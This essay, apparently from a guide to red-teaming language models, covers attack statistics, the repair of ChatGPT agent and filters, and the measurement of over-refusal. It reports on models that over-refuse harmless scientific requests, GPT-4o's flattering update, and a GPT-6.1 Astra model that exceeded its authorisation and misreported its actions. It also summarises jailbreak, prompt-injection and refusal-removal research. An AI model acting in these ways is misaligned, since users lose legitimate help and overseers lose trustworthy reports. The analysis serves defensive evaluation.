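Suppose a team makes 300 independent attacks on a model and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives this approximate upper limit. Anthropic's guide suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-message tests and 100 for complex conversations. If no attack succeeded, those numbers would give upper limits of about 0.3% and 3%.

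If each attempt to get a harmful output has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, chance of succeeding at least once. An average rate also doesn't show whether the weakness is spread across many requests or concentrated in a few. If each of 100 harmful requests works 1% of the time, trying each one 50 times will unlock about 39 of them. The average is still 1% if one request always works and the other 99 never do, but repeated tries will then unlock only that one.

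Both calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attackers read each refusal and change their approach. If an attacker's chance were 1% for the first ten attempts and then rose to 5% for the next 40, the chance of at least one success would be 88%. Attackers can also use a method the team never tried, in which case the 1% limit doesn't apply. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works reliably, other people can copy it and succeed on their first attempt.

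Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) gives some idea of how much adaptation helps attackers. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 proprietary models with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.3%. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations was 88.3%, but 43.5% with its reasoning mode on, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing the model's settings.

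Three Amazon models did worse on single prompts than in conversations. Nova Micro's failure rate was 64.9% on single prompts and 30.9% in conversations. An attacker who is free to adapt could open a conversation with the single prompt that works, so the lower rate probably reflects different attacks or goals, not a safer model. These rates are out of date because developers have since released stronger models, but the difference between the two tests is still a good reason to run both.

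### Recording a finding

A defensible record lets someone who wasn't there check the judgement and see where it might be wrong. For an invented version of the romance scam, it could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System | Model version, standing instructions, filters, reasoning mode, randomness setting and date |
| Threat model | A scammer with no technical skill wants money from bereaved people |
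| Evidence | The full transcript, with the failures at turns 5 and 7 marked |
| Attempts | 12 conversations using this approach, of which 3 failed |
| Uncertainty | A rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 57% if the attempts were independent |
| Rule | The fraud policy, with its version number and the exact sentence that the answer broke |
| Judges | Two reviewers called it a failure and one disagreed, with reasons; a fraud investigator sided with the majority; the judge model missed it |
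| Severity | High, because each victim could lose a great deal and the scammer can reuse the advice |
| Uplift | Moderate, because scripts exist online but the model adapted its messages to the victim's replies; an expert's estimate with no controlled trial |
| Open questions | Whether the same approach works in other languages or gets past the filters in the consumer app |

The organisers should also keep the transcripts that the judges passed, so they can reread them if the rule turns out to have been too narrow or the judge model faulty.

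## Turning findings into changes to the model or its release

After the red team records a finding like the romance scam, someone at the developer has to choose how to respond. Developers often combine several of the options below.

| Response | What changes | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain | How the model itself answers | Research staff who run post-training |
| Filter | Which requests or answers a separate model blocks | Safety engineers |
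| Restrict access | Which users get a capability, or which features the product has | Product managers, with advice from safety staff |
| Rewrite the policy | What counts as a failure | Policy staff |
| Delay, cancel or withdraw | When the public gets the model, or whether it does | Senior management |
| Accept the risk | Nothing, apart from perhaps a warning to users | Whoever is in charge of the product |

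A deployer has fewer options. It usually can't do much to retrain another company's model, but it can add a filter, drop a feature or switch models.

Filters are normally quicker to change than models, so developers often change them first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a rapid remediation team for jailbreaks found after release. The team may check that an attack works a second time and that the filters missed it. It may also patch the filters, update the policy and the tests, and consider whether the model needs retraining.

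### How a finding becomes training data

To retrain the model, staff pick out the prompts in the transcript that led to the failure and decide what the model should have answered. Training on one transcript might teach the model to avoid only that exact wording, so they have another model write variations with different victims, pretexts and languages. They also need harmless requests that look similar, such as a daughter's question about how to tell whether her widowed father's new girlfriend is a scammer. Without these, the model may learn to refuse anything about dating and bereavement.

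Each prompt then needs either a preferred answer for fine-tuning, which a person or another model writes, or a scoring rule for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight it gives each score shapes the model's behaviour.

The developer has to keep some findings out of training so that it can test the result. Suppose a red team found 20 ways to disguise a scam and a model wrote 500 variations of each, giving 10,000 prompts. If the developer trains on a random 9,000 and tests on the other 1,000, nearly every test prompt will closely resemble prompts in the training data. A high score would show only that the model has learned those 20 disguises. The developer would learn more by holding back four disguises, with all their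 variations, and testing whether the model handles disguises that weren't in its training data.

Tests made from findings also become less useful over time. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites and carries out tasks, scored at least 98.8% in every category of OpenAI's standard test for forbidden content. OpenAI said this test no longer gave a useful signal and planned to stop publishing it. On a harder set of longer, realistic conversations, its scores ranged from 80.3% to 98.9%.

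### GPT-4o's borrowed voices

When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it, OpenAI's staff first had to say what was wrong with that. Imitation could help with fraud, but Ahmad and colleagues say more simply that the assistant should keep to its preset voices. This made the finding much easier to test, because a program can compare a voice with a reference recording, whereas deciding whether a reply would help a fraudster takes considerable judgement.

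Because the testers had a wide range of voices and accents, OpenAI also used their recordings to check whether the model performed equally well and refused the same requests regardless of who was speaking.

Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm, but OpenAI built automated tests only for selected areas. Findings can also lead to new research. After testers noticed that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could encrypt a text so that another could decrypt it.

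### Refusals, written policies and safe completions

Before retraining, the developer has to decide how the model should respond to a dangerous request. For years the usual choice was a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two versions of a question about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded version but refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although both asked for the same information. Refusal training had made the model sensitive to the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

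A second method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason from a written policy. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant policy, then records its reasoning and answer. A judge model, which also has the policy, throws out examples with unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts in the remaining examples and trains the model on those examples, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. OpenAI used this method for o3 too, but it didn't prevent the firework mistake. That was probably because the model still had to choose between complying and refusing, and nothing in the neutral version of the question looked like a reason to refuse.

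OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. They keep the written policy but judge the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In reinforcement learning, one scoring model then rates each reply's safety from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the two numbers multiplied together. With invented scores, the firework question might work out like this:

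| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions with figures | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice, and where a licensed professional would find the figures | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The same advice with one detail that slightly breaks the policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Training favours the third reply over a bare refusal, as OpenAI intended. The last row shows a drawback of multiplying: a reply with a small violation can score higher if the violation makes it more useful. This may be related to a result that Yuan and colleagues report in a footnote. In their controlled experiment, safe completions did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mild.

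OpenAI had to rewrite its policy as well. The old rule on illegal activity required the model to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for advice or instructions. The new rule is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it still refuses if the user says they intend to hurt someone.

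The controlled experiment used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Among the safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, because a bare refusal scores 1 by definition.

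Human reviewers offer a better check because they used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

The failures also became less serious in OpenAI's released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a stronger model in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to its new safety training.

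### Repairing ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute had been attacking its protections against biological misuse since May. The American centre, CAISI, looked for both ordinary security flaws and flaws specific to AI.

CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's released product. By combining them with a trick that misled the AI, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the problem immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

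The British work took longer. In four rounds of attack and repair, the institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, meaning methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven. The two teams met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports in all. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its filters.

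The institute had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including OpenAI's internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitored the agent. OpenAI had also switched off account bans for the testers. OpenAI reports that the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one.

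Sixteen experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety tested the agent too. They submitted 179 reports, 25 of which complained that the model had refused something harmless. Sixteen of the reports exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so readers can't tell how many of the reports led to a fix.

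OpenAI then used the experts' prompts to test the model's training, and the agent answered 87.9% of them safely without help from filters. For the rest, OpenAI relied on two more models, a fast one that picked out anything related to biology and a slower one that judged whether it was dangerous. The slower model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of hard examples, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

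If the model and the filters failed independently, only 2% or 3% of the hardest attacks would get past both. But this estimate combines results from different sets of prompts, and one attack may defeat several layers. FAR.AI, an outside group that spent 40 hours testing the agent, warned that the agent relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure.

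OpenAI accepted a larger remaining risk from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In tests with hidden instructions to fetch private information and send it elsewhere, the agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing model. The company released the agent with other protections. It asked for confirmation before important actions and paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also disabled the agent's memory at launch so that an attacker would have less to steal. By December, OpenAI was using automated red-teaming to find and patch such weaknesses in its browser agent, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

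### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, before the agent's release, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI compared their reactions with those to the existing version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a fault that no official test measured, saying the model felt "slightly off".

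OpenAI discussed whether to hold the update back because of these impressions and decided to release it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

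One likely cause was a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. The A/B test couldn't correct for this well because it also measured what users liked.

OpenAI's decision to release the new version was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. The testers hadn't named flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. A company would also release very little if it stopped whenever someone felt uneasy. Still, OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations bothered them and turned those into a quick test. Running fifty prompts in which users proposed bad ideas on both the old and new versions might well have exposed the problem before the weekend.

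Before this, the tests that could block an OpenAI release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release too, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added flattery to its pre-release tests and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

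### Two decisions about Astra

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's rules in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

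Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI warned that the general version's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. Inside the company, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly and required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. Alignment here means, roughly, that the model acts as its developers intend.

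On 28 September, however, the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in reporting its work to users. In some internal tests it misreported its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

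NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement in the model, which was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence may be connected to the safety concerns, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its instructions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, so a later version may still reach the public.

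Restricting access suited GPT-6 Astra because the main danger was that people would misuse particular abilities. It would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a problem for trusted, well-meaning customers.

### What makes a finding binding

The threshold that applied to GPT-6 Astra was written well before the model existed. OpenAI acted on it while the evidence was still uncertain, because it could not rule out the danger. The flattering update, by contrast, was going to be released unless the testers could justify stopping it. A written threshold is most useful when it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model.

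Thresholds aren't strictly necessary, though. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was the more drastic one, even though Jain described its standard only in general terms. That standard fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception and unreliability block a release. But when a competitor is about to release something, a company can easily lower a standard that only it can see. In August, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

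Even a public threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an internal policy, and OpenAI had already deleted the framework's persuasion category. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, concluded that red-teaming needs externally set thresholds and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

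A finding also needs a named owner with the authority to act on it. An engineer who can patch a filter may not be able to delay a launch, so a serious finding should go to someone who can. If that person accepts the risk, they should explain why in writing and sign it. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Outside assessors reviewed the company's tests of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

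Deadlines work better for decisions than for repairs. OpenAI was able to fix the problems CAISI found in a day, but retraining a model in a hurry may create new faults. A sensible rule would give the owner a few days to choose a response and require the affected feature to be switched off if they miss the deadline. The developer can use a temporary measure in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions before restoring the old model.

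After the repair, testers need to retry the original attack, then try new variations, on the version the public will use. The people who found the flaw are well placed to do this because they know what nearly worked. The British institute's four rounds followed this pattern, and OpenAI said it would give the institute the updated system for further testing. If a finding is serious, the release should wait until the retest is over, because otherwise a failed retest would come too late to stop it.

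## Checking what else a fix changed

A retest shows whether a fix stopped the attack, but not whether the model now refuses to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses or has become easier to fool on another subject. To find that out, a developer has to test behaviour that nobody complained about, on both the old version and the new one.

### Why a narrow fix spreads

Post-training adjusts parameters that every answer depends on, so an engineer can't change only how a model handles romance scams. The training examples also usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 500 requests for weapons instructions, all disguised as scenes from a novel. The examples fit the rule "don't give weapons instructions", but they also fit "don't help with novels that have weapons in them". Training the model to answer similar but harmless requests helps rule out the second rule.

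In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) produced this mistake in two small models from Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests, collected 64 answers to each, and had three judge models label the answers. About half of the requests sometimes got a harmful answer and sometimes a safe one. They took the half of these that most often drew harmful answers, paired each request with one of the model's own safe answers, and trained the model on the pairs. In a second version, they added an equal number of harmless requests, written in the same role-playing style as the attacks and paired with helpful answers.

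| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Refusals of harmless requests that look like attacks | Refusals of ordinary harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Trained on attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Trained on attacks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, before | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Trained on attacks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
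| Trained on attacks and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

The first repair was excellent at stopping attacks, but afterward the larger model refused a third of ordinary requests and the smaller one more than half. Counting only successful attacks would have missed this. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Further training in general explains little of the change, because when they trained other copies on the same number of ordinary harmless requests, refusals of jailbreak look-alikes rose by at most 10 percentage points.

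The standard form of a refusal may be one reason models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 256 examples from a safety-training dataset, most refusals open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. A model trained on such examples is repeatedly trained to start with "I'm sorry, but I can't". Once it has produced those words, the most likely continuation is an excuse, even if the request was harmless.

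Research on the inside of models suggests another way to check what else a fix changed. While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. The difference is a candidate for what they call the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how to test a candidate. Removing it from the activations should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. If refusals on many subjects depend on one direction, training that strengthens refusals about weapons could easily strengthen refusals about fireworks or pest control too.

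### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to it, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench later applied the same idea to 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to over-refuse more, a pattern that SSP-Bench found again in 2026.

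In August 2026 Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models thousands of prompts from public benchmarks. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. Three of the six were large, recent models:

| Test | Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | Claude Opus 5, blocked by a filter | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused by the model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused by the model |
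| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest (harmless) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 6.2% | 17.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 15.7% | 13.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 59.7% | 34.6% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another. The newer sets still can, but the result depends on whether the tester measures the model alone or together with its filter. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5 without its filter refused less often than the other two models. With the filter included, it refused 23.6% of the prompts. The other companies' filters blocked far fewer. Across all 7,664 prompts, about half of Opus 5's refusals came from the filter, and 517 of the filter's 794 blocks were on prompts that the benchmarks label harmless. To prevent those blocks, Anthropic would need to change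 the filter rather than retrain the model.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the benchmarks select prompts that look dangerous. Some people would also dispute the label "harmless" for a few of them. The figures are useful mainly for comparing two versions of the same product.

Refusals also need a careful judge. When Jordan counted refusals by searching for typical opening phrases, GPT-5 mini seemed to refuse 32.8% of all prompts. The judges put the figure at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Opus 5 seemed to refuse 7.0% but actually refused 11.5%, because it declined more conversationally. A fix that changed only how a model refuses could therefore look like a change in how often it refuses.

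### What training on look-alikes achieves

In the Llama experiment, adding look-alikes roughly halved the larger model's needless refusals, but a few more attacks succeeded. Both kinds of refusal were still more than twice as common as before any fix.

The choice of attacks also matters. When Gupta and colleagues mixed look-alikes with a random half of the attacks instead of the hardest half, the larger model refused only 30% of look-alikes, but 7.9% of attacks got through. Neither version is better on both counts, so someone has to decide how many more look-alikes the model may refuse to block one more attack. Their models are small and old by 2026 standards. Larger ones may be better at telling a harmful request from a harmless one in the same style, but a developer would have to test that.

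Developers don't have to write all the look-alikes themselves. *FalseReject* (2025) offers about 16,000 harmless prompts that appear harmful, in 44 categories, and reports that training on them reduces needless refusals without damaging a model's general abilities. It also includes a separate test set of 1,100 human-checked prompts. A good score on that set is weaker evidence if the developer trained on the rest, since the same process produced both. A fairer test would use look-alikes that real users sent and the product refused.

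### Filters and the arithmetic of rare harms

Filters have the same problem, but it is easier to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model writes thousands of examples of both kinds. Anthropic then has them rephrased, translated and disguised, and trains the filters on the results. One filter checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

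Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method that got an early version of the system to give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

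Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, built the filters from a smaller model, and adjusted the score at which they block. In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model blocked 95% of attacks with the filters and 14% without them. The filters increased the computation needed by 23.7%. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

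Because harmful requests are rare, even a false-alarm rate this low means the filters block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The filters stop 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. They also block 0.38% of the other 9,999,000, which is about 38,000 harmless requests, or 40 for every harmful one they stop. The next table uses the same assumptions and changes only the false-alarm rate. The highest rate comes from a version that Sharma and colleagues trained with the same methods on their earlier, broader list of weapons.

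| Harmless requests blocked | Number | For each harmful request stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.74% | 174,000 | 183 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 40 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 5 |

The ratio depends just as much on how common the harm is. If only 1 request in a million were harmful, the 0.38% filter would block about 4,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. The acceptable ratio depends on what the filter prevents. Forty needless refusals would be far too many for blocking one rude joke, but reasonable for stopping someone who could really have made a chemical weapon. Few of the 950 people in the example would have got that far, though.

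The 0.05% comes from the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team first replaced the filter on requests with one that reads each answer together with its request. To save money, they then put a cheap screening filter in front of it. In the final design, the screening filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive filter.

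| System | Attempts by testers | Serious holes found | Production traffic refused | Added computing cost (older system = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious hole is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The drop in cost is large. The drop in refusals is smaller than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the filter was right to block. If 950 of the 5,000 blocked requests in the example were rightly blocked, the ratio would be slightly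 more than 4 to 1.

Some weak evidence suggests that the final system is harder to break. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious holes in 198,000 attempts. If holes appeared at random, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the system had not improved.

### Uneven effects

An average false-alarm rate can hide a group of users who get most of the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If chemistry made up 2% of traffic and accounted for all the extra refusals, an average of 0.38% would mean the filters blocked 19% of chemistry questions. A chemistry teacher would find the product unreliable, while most other users would never notice the filters.

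Biologists have some evidence of this. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests about designing or analysing proteins. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for a human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a protein that was a toxin or came from an organism under strict legal control. For human proteins, four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Among other companies' models, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the requests about human proteins, GPT-5.5 refused 58%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 92%.

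The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. Their results may reflect filters more than the models themselves, since nearly all of the Claude refusals gave the same kind of reason, which suggests they came from a few standard templates. Whether a filter or a model refused makes little difference to a scientist who needs the answer, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem.

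Models can also behave differently for users of different languages. Weidener and colleagues cite Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese more often than models from elsewhere. A fix based on English transcripts can miss an attack like the simple Khmer question in Singapore's second exercise, and it can also flag an innocent Khmer idiom.

Testing for the effects of dialect and identity requires pairs of requests that are identical except for one feature. A tester might write 500 harmless requests in standard English, have speakers of African American English or Singlish rewrite them, and compare the refusals. Testers can vary names, religions and ages in the same way. Jordan used this design to test whether refusals depend on who benefits from a request. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of requests made for the good of others and 76.5%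 of matching selfish ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Correcting one bias can create another failure, as happened with Google's Gemini in February 2024. Image generators tended to draw doctors and managers as white men, a kind of bias Microsoft's testers suspected when they asked for pictures of secretaries and bosses. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users then asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also showed America's founders as people of colour, and some users complained that it refused to draw white people when asked.

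Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people hadn't allowed for cases where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocent requests. Google didn't begin to bring the feature back until August, and then only for some users.

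The original complaint was fair, and showing a wider range of people is a good response to "draw a doctor". The fix would have passed a test limited to prompts of that kind. Google needed at least two more sets of prompts, one in which history determines what people looked like and one in which the user specifies it. Both are easy to think of, but a team testing for too little diversity has no particular reason to check whether its fix overcorrects.

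### Fixes that fit only the known attacks

A fix can also be too narrow if the model overfits, meaning that it does well on examples like those in its training and badly on new ones. Attacks held out of training can expose this, but only if they differ enough from the ones used in training. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on 5,681 attempts that used techniques and disguises absent from the training data. Cunningham and colleagues split some of their attacks by person, testing on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, which is sensible because people tend to reuse their own tricks.

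A held-out set becomes a less reliable test once developers use it to make decisions. To combine two filters, Cunningham and colleagues picked the weighting that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, so the score on that set is probably a little too good. They then had people attack the finished system, which is a better check because those attacks didn't exist when the filters were built.

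Held-out attacks still include only what testers have thought of so far. Anthropic's older type of filter had looked strong in 2025, but later testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the rebuilt version. Four of the attacks worked on every forbidden question, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Anthropic designed a third system to address these weaknesses and invited people to attack it again. The result of each round depends on who takes part. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the third system that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

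Each new round of red-teaming should repeat the old attacks, because a fix made in the fourth round may undo one made in the first. It should also test the real product, because retraining a filter doesn't fix errors in the software around it. During the 2025 programme, one participant seemed to have beaten the filters. In fact the filters had caught the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) reach the user afterwards.

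### What deployers inherit, and what they can break

A deployer can build a service for laboratories on someone else's model, test it thoroughly and launch it, then have it stop working because the developer updated the model or its filters. The name the deployer uses to call the model may stay the same after the update. Of the nine models that Jordan tested, only one had a name tied to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the other eight will test whatever the companies are running at the time.

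The Claude results in *RefusalBench* show how large a change between versions can be. The next table gives the share of requests that each version refused:

| Protein in the request | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| From a dangerous germ | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Toxin or strictly controlled organism | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A laboratory that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would have seen refusals of harmless work more than double, with no added protection in the most dangerous category, where the older version already refused everything. When a model carries out one step of an automated process, a refusal can stop all of it. Weidener and colleagues don't establish why Anthropic's model changed, so the increase may not be a side effect of a fix. They also count every refusal in the most dangerous category as correct, although those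 requests described legitimate research.

Updates don't always make models stricter. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases, found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, while one Qwen model gave slightly more. Deployers can't predict whether the next update will make a model refuse more or less. They can use a fixed version where the developer offers one, and test the model on a few hundred of their own prompts every night and before each planned change.

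Deployers can also weaken a fix by training a general model further, as many do with medical, legal or financial text. Chhabra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made models refuse harmful requests less often, even when every training example was harmless. The Llama experiment offers limited support for this. After training on ordinary harmless requests alone, the larger model's failure rate on one set of clearly harmful prompts rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. On another set, though, the same training made the smaller model safer.

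The damage may not show up in a simple test. Chhabra and colleagues examined a medical version of Llama 2, an old model. It refused all 100 harmful requests when asked directly, but an automated attack that searches for effective strings of text succeeded 31% of the time. They then added the original model's refusal direction to the medical model's parameters, without further training. In an early trial, this cut the attack's success rate to 4%, although the success rate of one other kind of attack rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The finished method changes only the parts of the model that are most active on harmful requests, so harmless answers stay mostly the same.

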